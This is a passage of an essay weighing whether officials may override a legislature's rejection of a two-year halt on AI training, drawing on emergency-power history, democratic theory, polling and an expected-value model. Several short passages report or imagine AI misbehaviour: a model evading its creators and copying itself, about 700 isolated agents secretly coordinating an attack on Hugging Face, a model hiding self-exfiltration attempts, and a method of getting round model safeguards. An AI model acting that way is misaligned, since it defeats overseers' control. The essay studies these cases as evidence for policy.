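Brinkmann also points out that Bangladesh may have the will to protect its citizens from climate change but not the power. By Mittiga's definition, its government would then be illegitimate because of a threat it arguably didn't cause. AI makes this problem worse because most countries have no leading AI developers and can't stop a training run abroad. If AI could kill everyone, nearly every government would therefore lack foundational legitimacy. Mittiga could avoid this by condemning only governments that could act but don't. The legislature that rejected the halt would still be open to criticism, but Mittiga would then be judging governments by their choices as well as by whether their citizens are safe.

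### Democracies that can't act and democracies that won't

In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, the political scientists Lazar and Wallace (2025) argue that climate change is urgent and dangerous but isn't an emergency in the legal sense. Emergency powers are for situations that are also sudden and temporary, when a government has no time to pass ordinary laws. Governments do have time to pass laws about climate change. People who want emergency powers anyway are complaining that democracies won't act even though they can, and Lazar and Wallace call this "at heart a refusal of democracy".

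They distinguish an emergency from a crisis. Anyone can call something a crisis, but an emergency exists only after the proper authority has declared one under the law. They compare a crisis to a declaration of love and an emergency to a marriage contract. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) describes how political actors try to turn a crisis into an emergency in AI policy. By presenting commercial AI as an existential threat to the nation, these actors can claim that the threat justifies measures outside normal politics. The claim may be true, but making it doesn't give anyone legal powers.

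Lazar and Wallace also have practical objections. Using emergency powers to get around democratic failures leaves dangerous powers available to later leaders, who may use them for a different cause. Constant talk of emergencies may also make people less willing to heed a warning about an approaching wildfire. And one country's emergency measures can't stop climate change unless other important countries act too.

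Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, accepts that emergency powers are justifiable only when necessary, and notes that he based his limits on Lazar's earlier work. He denies that he would approve of forced abortions and sterilisations. The population policies he had in mind were access to contraception, tax incentives, and education and jobs for women. He also denies wanting rule by experts or a ban on politicians with unorthodox views about the climate. That last denial fairly describes what he recommends, but his 2021 article did say that governments might justifiably disqualify candidates with a history of climate denial, if nothing less would keep people safe.

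He thinks that requiring an emergency to be sudden and temporary is an ad hoc way of excluding climate change. Suppose scientists discover that an asteroid will very probably hit the Earth by the end of the century, and that only decades of work starting now could prevent mass extinction. The danger wouldn't be sudden and the measures wouldn't be temporary, but he thinks this would clearly be an emergency.

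Mittiga also asks who the proper authorities are. By September 2024, 2,364 jurisdictions had declared a climate emergency, including 18 national governments and the European Union. If an emergency is whatever the proper authority declares it to be, Lazar and Wallace need to explain why these declarations don't count. They reply that most came from bodies without the relevant authority and had no legal effect. That may be true of town councils, but it is harder to argue for the 18 national governments.

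Mittiga says there isn't enough evidence that Western democracies handle climate change better than authoritarian regimes, and that these two systems aren't the only options. He thinks fossil fuel companies and other polluters have captured Western governments. He proposes disruptive protest and citizens' assemblies with legal authority, whose members would ideally be chosen by lot. He accepts that some people would consider the assemblies' decisions authoritarian.

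The asteroid example shows that a slow danger can require immediate action, but not that the action requires emergency powers, because a legislature with decades to prepare could pass an asteroid defence law in the ordinary way. Suddenness matters because it leaves legislators no time to decide. AI could leave them no time even if the danger had been building for years. For example, a developer might announce a training run that would finish before the legislature could meet. An official who paused the run until legislators voted would be using emergency powers for their usual purpose, which Lazar and Wallace describe as letting the government act first and having the legislature review its actions afterwards.

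In the case of the halt, the legislature has already deliberated and voted no, so lack of time can't justify acting without its approval. Even if companies had captured the legislature, Mittiga's own remedy is to give power to a more democratic body, which wouldn't justify a president acting alone. An official would have a better case if important new evidence appeared after the vote, because the legislature wouldn't have considered it. The official could then pause the training runs until the legislature did so.

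### Who declares the emergency?

The jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, a situation in which ordinary law no longer applies. He argued that nobody can write rules in advance for emergencies whose form is unknown. He concluded that someone has to decide when an emergency exists and what to do about it, and he thought liberal democracy had no single person who could.

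Mittiga answers that nearly every modern government has explicit provisions for emergencies. Lazar and Wallace add that these normally involve several branches, with legislators giving consent and courts reviewing what the executive does. Schmitt was right that no statute can list every possible emergency, but it doesn't follow that one person must have the final say. A court or legislature can still overturn a decision that someone else had to make quickly.

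The Roman Republic separated the power to declare an emergency from the power to deal with it. A consul named the dictator, usually on the Senate's advice, for a particular task and for no more than six months. *Constitutional Dictatorship* (Rossiter, 1948) begins with Machiavelli's warning that republics without such an institution will generally be ruined in times of grave danger. The dictatorship worked best against an enemy army, because everyone could see the threat and see when it had ended. A dictator appointed to prevent a forecast disaster would have no victory to show that his work was done. The limits on the office also lasted only as long as powerful men respected them, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

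Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution allowed the president to issue emergency decrees and suspend basic rights, although the parliament, the Reichstag, could cancel his measures. In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected the government's financial plans, and President Paul von Hindenburg enacted them by decree. When the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new decree. Imposing the halt after the legislature has rejected it would be uncomfortably close to what Hindenburg did.

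Lazar and Wallace argue that repeated use of these powers discredited democracy and made rule by decree seem normal. After the Reichstag building burned on 27 February 1933, Hindenburg suspended key civil liberties at the Nazis' urging, which opened the way to Hitler's complete takeover. Weimar also suffered an economic depression and had large parties that wanted to end democracy, so emergency decrees were not the only cause of its collapse. But the events of 1930 show that a legislature's right to cancel an emergency offers little protection if the executive can dissolve the legislature for using it.

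American law doesn't settle who could declare an AI emergency. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but didn't disclose a specific national security finding or state its legal basis. Access returned in stages and was fully restored by 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method.

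The order shows that an executive can already get a leading model withdrawn within about a day, on grounds that outsiders can't check. It didn't overrule Congress, which hadn't voted on the matter. Perez points out that Congress has created no system for stopping dangerous AI, which leaves open who may order a halt and on what evidence.

### The disaster that never happens

Emergency government has usually relied on approval after the event. A mayor who floods farmland to save a town can later show people how high the river rose. The legal scholar Slate (2023) argues in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox* that this doesn't work for a disaster that a government has only forecast. If the government prevents the disaster, nobody observes the emergency that was supposed to justify its actions.

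People would learn little from surviving about whether a halt had been needed. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the advisers are right about the danger and a 50 per cent chance that there is practically none. Suppose also that, if the advisers are right, the halt lowers the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 7 per cent. The government imposes the halt and everyone survives. Survival had a 93 per cent chance if the advisers were right and a 100 per cent chance if they were wrong, so the voter's confidence in them should fall to 0.93 ÷ (0.93 + 1), or about 48 per cent, even if the halt is what prevented extinction.

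The legislators who rejected it would have the same problem. If there were no halt and everyone survived, the voter's confidence in the advisers should fall to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 1), or about 47 per cent. Survival would barely support the claim that rejecting the halt had been safe, and only extinction could prove either side right.

Slate responds by dropping the requirement that an emergency be observed. He uses the Talmud's discussion of how to prevent a civilisation-scale catastrophe to develop a theory of how governments can legitimately act on foresight. Any theory of this kind has to judge an intervention by what people had good reason to believe beforehand. We judge many ordinary precautions the same way, which is why we think a driver was sensible to wear a seat belt even if she didn't crash.

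We have statistics on car crashes but none on AI-caused extinctions. If a government's legitimacy depends on its foresight, then whether it can legitimately act on a forecast depends on how good the forecast is and who checked it. Acting against a forecast danger could therefore be legitimate in principle, but that doesn't help the advisers much while their estimate is disputed.

When the government orders a company to withdraw a finished model, independent researchers can still examine the model to see whether the order was reasonable, even if the order prevented any harm. The halt would stop developers from making the models in question, so supporters of the halt would have to justify it with tests of earlier models or with what happened in laboratories abroad.

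### Would the halt pass Mittiga's tests?

The necessity test is hard to meet because the legislature rejected only one bill and might still accept a weaker one, such as a licensing system. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) contrasts emergency powers, which might restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, with licences for training and release, which would try to prevent the emergency far in advance. As with Halstead's principle, the official would first have to rule out such alternatives.

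Supporters of the halt can reply that time is running out. Mittiga distinguishes an "emergency of effects", in which the harm is arriving, from an "emergency of action", in which the chance to prevent it is disappearing. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives reasons to think that AI could create the second kind. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few can run it afterwards. Once a dangerous model exists, it may be impossible to prove to other countries that every copy has been deleted, so it would be much easier never to train it.

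Barnett adds that people may not recognize when they are about to reach the point of no return, and concludes that governments should prepare early. This is a good argument for passing laws now that would make a later halt possible, but a worse one for overriding a vote, because an official could claim at any time that this was the last chance and nobody could prove him wrong.

The result of the success test depends on how strictly we read it. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks sustained restraint of almost any kind requires international verification, since a country that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Better training methods would also weaken a limit based on the size of a training run. He cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over two years, that compounds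 to a factor of 9 to 3,600, so a run small enough to be legal might eventually produce a model that the halt was meant to prevent.

The halt would still have a reasonable chance of gaining time for a treaty or for safety research, because most of the leading developers would have to stop. But Mittiga's test requires a reasonable chance of overcoming the crisis, and a two-year halt in one country probably couldn't do that alone.

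The halt does best on proportionality. It would not cancel elections or imprison anyone who obeyed it, and people could keep using existing models. But the measures that would make it more effective would also make it more intrusive. Barnett expects that governments would have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months, and might have to track who owns the chips. An official who began with a narrow ban could end up with power over what scientists may study.

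Proportionality also depends on how likely the disaster is. Mittiga requires a "serious and credible" threat but doesn't say how probable it must be. A lack of precedents isn't good evidence of safety. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, warn against the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience, and say that analysts haven't thought of many of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. But officials can't tell which measure would prevent a danger that nobody has imagined. When informed estimates range from practically zero to 10 per cent, a pause of a few weeks is easier to justify than a two-year halt, because it would do much less harm if the danger turned out not to exist.

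The danger has no end date, unlike the halt. Two years after a flood, everyone can see whether the river is back within its banks. But if researchers made no progress during the halt, the advisers' reasons for it would be just as strong at the end. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully explained when a system could resume. Without such a standard, officials could keep renewing the halt because nobody had proved that AI was safe, which may be impossible to prove. Requiring the legislature to approve each renewal would help, but the halt began without this legislature's approval.

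### What would make an AI emergency recognisable?

People outside the government would need evidence they could check. The clearest evidence would be an event already under way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a loss of control in which an AI evades its creators and acquires resources on its own to copy itself and gain power. Cloud companies, banks and foreign governments could find traces of such an event, so the public wouldn't have to rely on one agency's word.

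The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that this kind of checking is possible. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Early accounts described a single system that had gone too far in pursuing its test objective. Perez reports that later investigations, including one by researchers outside OpenAI, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had managed to communicate, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. An official who declared an emergency in the first few days would have been right that something serious had happened but wrong about what it was. The incident justified shutting down those agents immediately, but it didn't show that every large training run threatened humanity.

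Emergency powers are well suited to closing a data centre that is running a rogue AI, an example from *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). The danger is present, the government knows which machines to switch off, and the legislature can review the decision the following week. The paper adds that, unfortunately, governments may need to experience an emergency before they consider a broader halt.

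Insisting on such an event in every case would be reckless, because it might come too late for anyone to respond. Test results could provide earlier evidence. For example, independent evaluators might find that a new model repeatedly tried to copy itself out of a secure laboratory and hid its attempts, and that larger models did this more successfully. If the sceptical advisers had said beforehand which results would change their minds, nobody could accuse the evaluators of choosing a standard to fit their findings. The results would also have to show that stopping large training runs would reduce the danger.

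If tests like these convinced most of the sceptics after the vote, officials would have good grounds to pause the largest runs for a few weeks and take the evidence to the legislature. If the legislators examined it and voted against the halt again, officials could no longer use lack of time as an excuse for acting without them. Officials who imposed the halt anyway would have to argue openly that the danger justified overruling an informed democratic decision.

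## Are democracies worse than the alternatives at preventing extinction?

An official who overrules an informed vote assumes that legislatures handle extinction risks badly and that someone else would do better. In *Existential risk and equal political liberty*, Porter and Gibbons (2024) defend something close to the first assumption. They argue from within the theory of John Rawls, who held that justice requires equal basic liberties, so their argument is aimed at people who would reject Arneson's view that only results matter.

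### Choosing a government behind the veil of ignorance

Rawls asks which principles people would agree on if they didn't know their own class, talents or religion. Behind this "veil of ignorance" they can't rig the rules in their own favour, but they still know general facts about psychology and politics. He thinks they would guarantee everyone the same basic liberties, including an equal vote.

People behind the veil also don't know which generation they belong to, so they have to choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Porter and Gibbons point out that nobody would want earlier generations to have followed principles that made extinction more likely. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has roughly a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe in the next century, and add that a figure several times lower would still worry anyone behind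 the veil. Rawls thinks people's basic needs come before their liberties, because people can't use their liberties until those needs are met, and extinction threatens both.

People behind the veil would also know democracies' weaknesses. Most voters know little about policy, because learning takes time and one vote almost never changes a result. Because a single vote matters so little, a voter also loses almost nothing by holding a comfortable false belief, whereas a partisan who changes her mind may lose friends. Politicians seeking re-election prefer policies with benefits that voters will notice soon, and they can leave the burdens to people too young to vote or not yet born. Porter and Gibbons suggest that this last problem, short-termism, may be the most important.

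They use a story about horse racing to explain what follows. Forrest has a few minutes to bet on several races of different kinds, and no time to inspect the horses. He sees a young horse hobble past with three legs in casts. He should doubt that this horse is the favourite in every race, unless he has some reason to believe that the others are in even worse condition. The injured horse stands for democracy, and the other horses stand for every other political system that people could set up, most of which nobody has tried.

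Porter and Gibbons conclude that people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance have a reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice, and that they should prefer political experimentalism, which lets societies try some non-democratic systems and find out which handle complex, long-term problems best. These systems would have to meet Rawls's other requirements, such as liberty of conscience and fair equality of opportunity, which rules out dictatorships. The candidates include an epistocracy that gives ignorant voters less influence, government by people drawn by lot, and mixtures of the two.

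They don't claim to know which system would minimise existential risk, or even that democracy wouldn't. They also offer only a reason against requiring democracy, which other considerations might outweigh. One they don't assess is Rawls's argument that equal political liberty supports citizens' self-respect.

With these caveats, the argument does not support an official who wants to impose the halt. It concerns which constitutions could be just, whereas an official who overrides the legislature is breaking the rules of an existing democratic constitution rather than trying out a better one.

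### Can ignorant voters still decide well?

Some theorists, known as epistemic democrats, think that groups can be much wiser than their members. They often appeal to a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose that 10,001 people vote on two options, and that each independently has a 51 per cent chance of picking the better one. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each voter has only a 49 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time.

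Porter and Gibbons reply that on many important questions voters probably do worse than chance, and that the right answer often isn't on the ballot. This is a good reply in the case of AI. Most people can't work out for themselves whether a two-year halt would make extinction less likely, and voters who get their opinions from the same few sources aren't judging independently.

Epistemic democrats also argue that voters can use shortcuts, such as following a party or a better-informed commentator. Porter and Gibbons answer that finding a reliable guide takes effort too, and that people often choose one because it is entertaining or agrees with them. Polling on AI gives this some support. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity.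 The figure has since risen to 61 per cent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44 per cent. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so political loyalty probably explains part of the difference, although this doesn't show which group is wrong.

This exchange leaves out voters' power to remove a government that has failed. Voters only have to notice the failure, and they don't need to understand virology to vote out a minister who let hospitals run out of oxygen. Extinction would leave nobody to punish the government, but a government that expects punishment for smaller failures has a reason to keep its disease laboratories and regulators in good order.

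Other critics accept that today's democracies are short-sighted and propose reforming them. Constitutions could protect future generations, and an ombudsman could enforce the protection. Parliaments could reserve seats for young people or give young people's votes more weight. A chamber drawn by lot could check the elected one. Porter and Gibbons think such reforms might make politics less short-sighted but would leave voters' ignorance and irrationality in place, so a country might merely get "ignorant and irrational long-termism". They think chambers drawn by lot are the most promising, because the members could hear from experts and spend time on a question. But they object that these chambers would mostly be advisory, and that screening out especially ignorant people might produce a better chamber.

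The objection that such a chamber would only advise is weak, since a legislature could give it binding powers. A screened chamber might do better, but somebody would have to write the test, and those who passed might still have biases that nobody has thought to measure, as Estlund worries. Porter and Gibbons can dismiss every reform mainly because their standard is so high. They ask whether a reformed democracy would *always* minimise existential risk, and one could reasonably doubt that of any system.

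### Does doubt about democracy favour anything else?

Forrest's doubts about the colt don't tell him which other horse to bet on, but he does at least know that most racehorses don't have three legs in casts. We don't know anything so encouraging about the alternatives to democracy. Most of those that have governed countries for long were monarchies, military governments and one-party states, and their rulers were often ignorant and short-sighted too. In a fairer analogy, the colt would already have raced many of the other horses and usually beaten them, despite its casts.

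Porter and Gibbons accept that democracies may outperform today's autocracies, but they argue that liberal institutions, such as free markets and legal rights, may be the reason, and that a liberal system without equal votes might do even better. There is very little experience of such systems. Hong Kong came close in the last decades of British rule. It had a free press, independent courts and a governor nobody in Hong Kong had elected, but the governor answered to an elected government in London. People who can't remove their rulers may find it hard to make them respect a free press for long.

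The argument could also count against liberties other than the vote. A free press can publish instructions for making a virus, and nobody knows that free scientific research always minimises existential risk. Porter and Gibbons acknowledge that if other liberties hinder protection against extinction, people behind the veil may have reason to reject those too. Readers who find that alarming have reason to ask whether this kind of doubt is enough to remove anything from what justice requires.

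Experimenting with constitutions is also unusually difficult when the failure would be extinction. Porter and Gibbons concede that we can't wait for an existential catastrophe to see which system copes best. And because rogue AI would threaten every country at once, if ten countries tried ten constitutions, either all of them would survive or none would, and the survivors couldn't tell which constitution had helped. Researchers would need another basis for comparison, and Porter and Gibbons suggest looking at how far a system promotes informed, rational and long-term decisions in general.

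An experiment can also fail because the people in charge refuse to end it. If voters can't stop a trial, it might turn into a permanent tyranny, which Porter and Gibbons themselves count as an existential catastrophe. A smaller trial would be much safer. A legislature could, for example, put a board of qualified scientists in charge of laboratory safety for five years and then compare the number of accidents with a neighbouring country's. That would teach us something about expert government, but probably too late for advisers who think the next generation of AI models could kill everyone.

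### Pandemics, floods and climate policy

Unlike extinction, smaller disasters happen often enough to compare how democracies and non-democracies handle them. Porter and Gibbons cite the Covid-19 pandemic as an example of democracies failing their citizens, but add that most existing non-democracies would also have been badly prepared for a deadlier virus.

*The politics of COVID-19* (Landman and Smallman-Raynor, 2023) found no significant association between any of its five measures of democracy and excess deaths, the number above what earlier years would lead us to expect. Democracies did worse in the official statistics. Across 155 countries in 2020 and 2021, the more democratic ones reported significantly more cases and deaths. In a simpler comparison of selected countries up to June 2022, democracies reported an average of 191 deaths per 100,000 people and autocracies 52. But a government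 can lower its official toll by testing fewer people or defining a Covid death narrowly.

Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, looked for signs of concealment in monthly data from March 2020 to December 2021. They estimated how deaths varied with a country's score on a 0-to-1 index of liberal democracy, controlling for factors such as age, income, vaccination and reported infections. The figures below are the estimated difference in monthly deaths per 100,000 people between a country at the top of the index and one at the bottom.

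| Outcome | 93 countries that recorded total deaths | 158 countries, some with estimated totals |
|---|---|---|
| Official Covid deaths | 4.5 more in the democracy (weak evidence) | 3.6 more in the democracy |
| Excess deaths | 10.7 fewer in the democracy (weak evidence) | 5.3 fewer in the democracy (not statistically significant) |
| Excess deaths minus official Covid deaths | 15.1 fewer in the democracy | 8.9 fewer in the democracy |

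The strongest result, in the bottom row, suggests that autocracies hid deaths. Belarus, for instance, never reported more than 11 Covid deaths in a day before 18 August 2021. Neumayer and Plümper also conclude that democracies did better at keeping people alive, but the evidence for this is weak in one sample and absent in the other. Holding reported infections constant may also favour democracies. If an autocracy hid infections as well as deaths, it would seem to have lost more people than a democracy with the same number of *reported* infections, even if it had handled the virus equally well. The two studies are therefore good evidence against an autocratic advantage, but only slight evidence of a democratic one.

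Research on epidemics in general is more favourable to democracy. *Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths* estimates that democracy reduces deaths in epidemics by about 70 per cent, other things being equal. An effect that large probably reflects other differences between countries as well. Still, the result comes from free and fair elections as well as from limits on the executive, which counts against the suggestion that liberal institutions explain all of it.

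Floods are useful to study because governments have little control over when it rains. In *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding*, Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues examined 2,225 floods between 2000 and 2018. Their models predicted fewer deaths where governments were accountable and effective, and many more where there had been recent armed conflict. If every country had had New Zealand's political conditions, the average predicted deaths per flood for the 311 floods from 2015 onwards would have fallen from about 93 to 48.

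But New Zealand is peaceful and well administered as well as democratic. When Vesco and colleagues changed one condition at a time, the predicted toll fell by 4 to 48 per cent. They say these conditions are too closely connected to one another and to a country's wealth to separate their effects cleanly. They also warn that disaster figures from closed societies are less reliable.

Competent administration may matter as much as elections. *Gimme Shelter* reports that more democracy is associated with fewer victims of natural disasters only where public institutions work well. Where they work badly, more people seem to suffer in democracies than in authoritarian states. Knutsen and Kolvani similarly argue that democracy and a capable state complement each other in limiting deaths from Covid-19. This is a reason to staff and fund a safety regulator well, which a legislature can do without giving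 up any power.

Climate change is a better test of short-termism, because governments have to impose costs now to prevent harm later. In *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025) report that liberal democracies tend to have stricter climate policies than autocracies and to have made more progress in cutting emissions, although virtually none is doing enough to reach net zero by 2050. If democratic institutions caused the difference, countries that lost them should do worse. Yet across 160 countries from 1991 to 2022, Bernauer and Böhmelt found that a marked decline in democracy had no measurable effect on climate policy adoption or emissions.

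*Democracy, electoral systems and emissions* describes a similar puzzle, in which democracies emit less than non-democracies, but a country's emissions don't fall in the same way when it becomes more democratic. Institutions may take decades to have an effect, and Bernauer and Böhmelt counted the adoption of policies but not their repeal. Something else about long-established democracies may also explain their lower emissions. Either way, these findings give little support to the view that autocracies do better, and Shen (2024), in *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?*, complains that researchers have often simply assumed that authoritarian governments have an advantage.

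This evidence counts against anyone who points to a real autocracy as a model, but it doesn't refute Porter and Gibbons, whose preferred systems don't exist yet and so have no record. How far it applies to AI is harder to judge, because floods and epidemics recur and voters can see which governments coped badly, whereas no government has yet had to prevent a rogue AI from killing everyone.

### Are voters complacent about AI?

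Porter and Gibbons say that most existential risks are distant, improbable and complicated, so they expect short-sighted voters to neglect them. The danger behind the halt is complicated, but the advisers who want the halt think it is neither distant nor improbable. Even a selfish voter who never thinks beyond the next election has a reason to care about a 10 per cent chance of dying before it. Porter and Gibbons rely on dangers like asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics, where short-termism is a more plausible explanation of neglect. They don't rely on AI because they think it is controversial whether AI is an existential risk.

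American voters don't seem complacent about AI. In a September poll of 2,140 US adults (margin of error 2.9 percentage points), 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, while only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported almost the same result in February, so the concern wasn't short-lived.

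*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about 8 in 10 people in the September poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

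AI has also become an election issue. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres featured prominently in major races ahead of the November midterms, and that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

In the United States, then, the public appears more cautious than the president, who has resisted calls to slow AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. If an American legislature rejected the halt, lobbying or fear of China might be a more obvious explanation than ignorant and short-sighted voters. By Halstead's own reasoning, the remedy could then be a procedure that gave voters more influence. However, these figures come from one country, and other electorates may be less worried.

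### Would voters accept the costs?

The halt would delay medicines and eliminate jobs, and polls that ask whether AI is developing too fast without mentioning these harms can't show whether people would accept them. A Fox News poll comes closer because it asked voters to choose between caution and staying ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 preferred caution. But for most people, falling behind China is a more remote harm than losing a job. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, while the halt would stop the largest training runs completely for two years.

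People's views on data centres depend heavily on what they would have to pay. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 per cent would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 per cent if their energy bill would rise by $5 a month, and to 12 per cent for a $50 rise. The small costs that turned people against the AI industry here could just as easily turn them against a safety policy that made something else more expensive.

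Opposition to data centres is weak evidence of concern about extinction for the same reason. In the Politico poll, 29 per cent of people said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern and 24 per cent named the risk of blackouts. These harms are immediate and local, as Porter and Gibbons would expect. Opposing a data centre may also save people money, so it doesn't show whether they would make sacrifices to prevent a catastrophe. Even voters who would accept a costly safety law might not know which party to choose. Labow reports that 39 per cent of adults in the September poll trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans. Concern about AI may therefore have little effect on how people vote.

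The polls also don't show that voters would choose good measures. Blocking one data centre does little to prevent extinction if the developer can build it in the next county. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28 per cent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. According to Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, Americans are much more worried that people will use AI to harm others than that AI itself will threaten humanity. A law written to stop criminals might do nothing about a model that escapes its developers' control. In a March 2026 poll, 34 per cent of adults said they knew "just some" about AI and 19 per cent said "hardly anything" (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

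Ordinary voters, though, only need to elect legislators who will appoint competent people and listen to them. They don't have to design a licensing system themselves, any more than they have to design a bridge. Voters' ignorance would be a stronger reason to hand the decision to experts if the experts agreed about the danger, but the government's advisers disagree about it.

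## What if the experts are wrong or the power is abused?

If the government's scientific advisers could overrule the legislature on dangerous technologies, they might prevent extinction. But they might also misjudge the danger, or someone less scrupulous might take over their powers and never give them up. Permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, so anyone who supports expert rule as a way to prevent extinction has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of tyranny.

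### Weighing extinction against tyranny

Let *p* be the chance of extinction and *t* the chance of permanent tyranny. Let *L* be the loss from extinction, and *k* how bad permanent tyranny is relative to extinction, so that *k* = 0.5 means half as bad. Let *c* be the ordinary harms and wrongs of bypassing democracy, such as lost jobs and unfairness to the voters whom officials ignored.

If the legislature decides, the expected loss is *pL* + *ktL*. If the experts decide, *p* and *t* have different values, and we have to add *c*. Comparing the two sums and dividing by *L*, expert rule does better only if:

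fall in *p* > *k* × (rise in *t*) + *c* ÷ *L*

People who appeal to high stakes are right that the last term, *c* ÷ *L*, becomes tiny when *L* is large. Suppose *c* is as bad as a million deaths. If *L* is the death of the eight billion people alive today, the term is about 0.01 percentage points. If we also count a trillion people who would otherwise live in the future, it is about 0.0001 points. But the tyranny term doesn't shrink as *L* grows, because a regime that lasted forever would rule those trillion people too, so counting them makes both catastrophes worse.

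In an invented example, the chance of extinction under the legislature is 10 per cent and the chance of permanent tyranny is 1 per cent. Expert rule lowers the chance of extinction to 8 per cent but raises the chance of tyranny to 4 per cent, because a would-be dictator could take over a body that can override the legislature. If tyranny is 0.8 times as bad as extinction, the 3-point rise in *t* is as bad as a 2.4-point rise in *p*. This outweighs the 2-point fall in *p*, so expert rule is worse. If tyranny is half as bad as extinction, the rise in *t* is equivalent to only 1.5 points, so expert rule is better unless *c* is more than 0.5 per cent of *L*, which is equivalent to 40 million deaths if eight billion lives are at stake.

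The result depends on the value of *k*, which people can reasonably disagree about. Billions of people have lived under dictators, and few of them would have preferred everyone to die, which suggests that *k* is below 1. But a regime that tortured most of its subjects forever might be worse than extinction.

The example above assumes that the experts always make extinction less likely, but they could also make it more likely. A halt could raise the danger if it stopped the most careful developers while reckless ones abroad took the lead, or if companies stockpiled chips for two years and then made one enormous jump. Suppose the experts cut *p* to 6 per cent when they are right and raise it to 14 per cent when they are wrong. If they were right half the time, the average chance of extinction would stay at 10 per cent, so they would have to be right more often than that to do any good. To bring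 it down to 8 per cent, as in the example above, they would have to be right 75 per cent of the time.

Leaving the risk of extinction unchanged isn't enough if the experts have also made tyranny more likely. The table below leaves out *c* and keeps the 3-point rise in *t*.

| Badness of tyranny relative to extinction (*k*) | What the rise in *t* counts for | Is a fall in *p* from 10 to 8 per cent enough? | How often the experts must be right to break even |
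|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 points | Yes | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 points | Yes | About 69% |
| 0.8 | 2.4 points | No | 80% |
| 1 | 3 points | No | 87.5% |

The advisers could reply that these figures overstate the harm of a mistake. An unnecessary halt might raise the chance of extinction only from 10 to 11 per cent. If a correct one still cut it to 6 per cent, experts would need to be right only 20 per cent of the time to avoid raising the risk on average. A policy that does little harm when mistaken requires much less expertise.

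### What the calculation leaves out

The formula includes only two catastrophes, extinction and permanent tyranny. A twenty-year dictatorship or a war would have to be counted in *c*, which could then be very large. The formula also covers only one decision, but one override makes the next easier. If a government made ten overrides, each with a separate 1 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, the total chance would be almost 10 per cent. Finally, the formula compares only two options, but the legislature might accept a weaker law that made extinction less likely without making tyranny more likely.

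Many proceduralists would also deny that a large enough *L* can cancel the wrong of ignoring a vote. On Estlund's view, expert rule could pass this test without giving anyone a right to rule.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who have both worked at research centres on existential risk, distrust all such calculations. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that nobody knows the probabilities and that numbers make personal guesses look objective. It cites a calculation by Bostrom that assumes a 1 per cent chance of 10⁵⁴ future people. On that assumption, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion lives. Someone who accepted this could excuse almost any abuse of power as a precaution.

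Cremer and Kemp are right to find this alarming. But if permanent tyranny would ruin the same vast future as extinction, a tiny increase in its probability would be just as intolerable, and Bostrom's arithmetic would give no special support to emergency rule. The arithmetic is still useful for showing what supporters of expert rule have to compare, even if nobody can confidently fill in the numbers.

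### How much do AI experts disagree?

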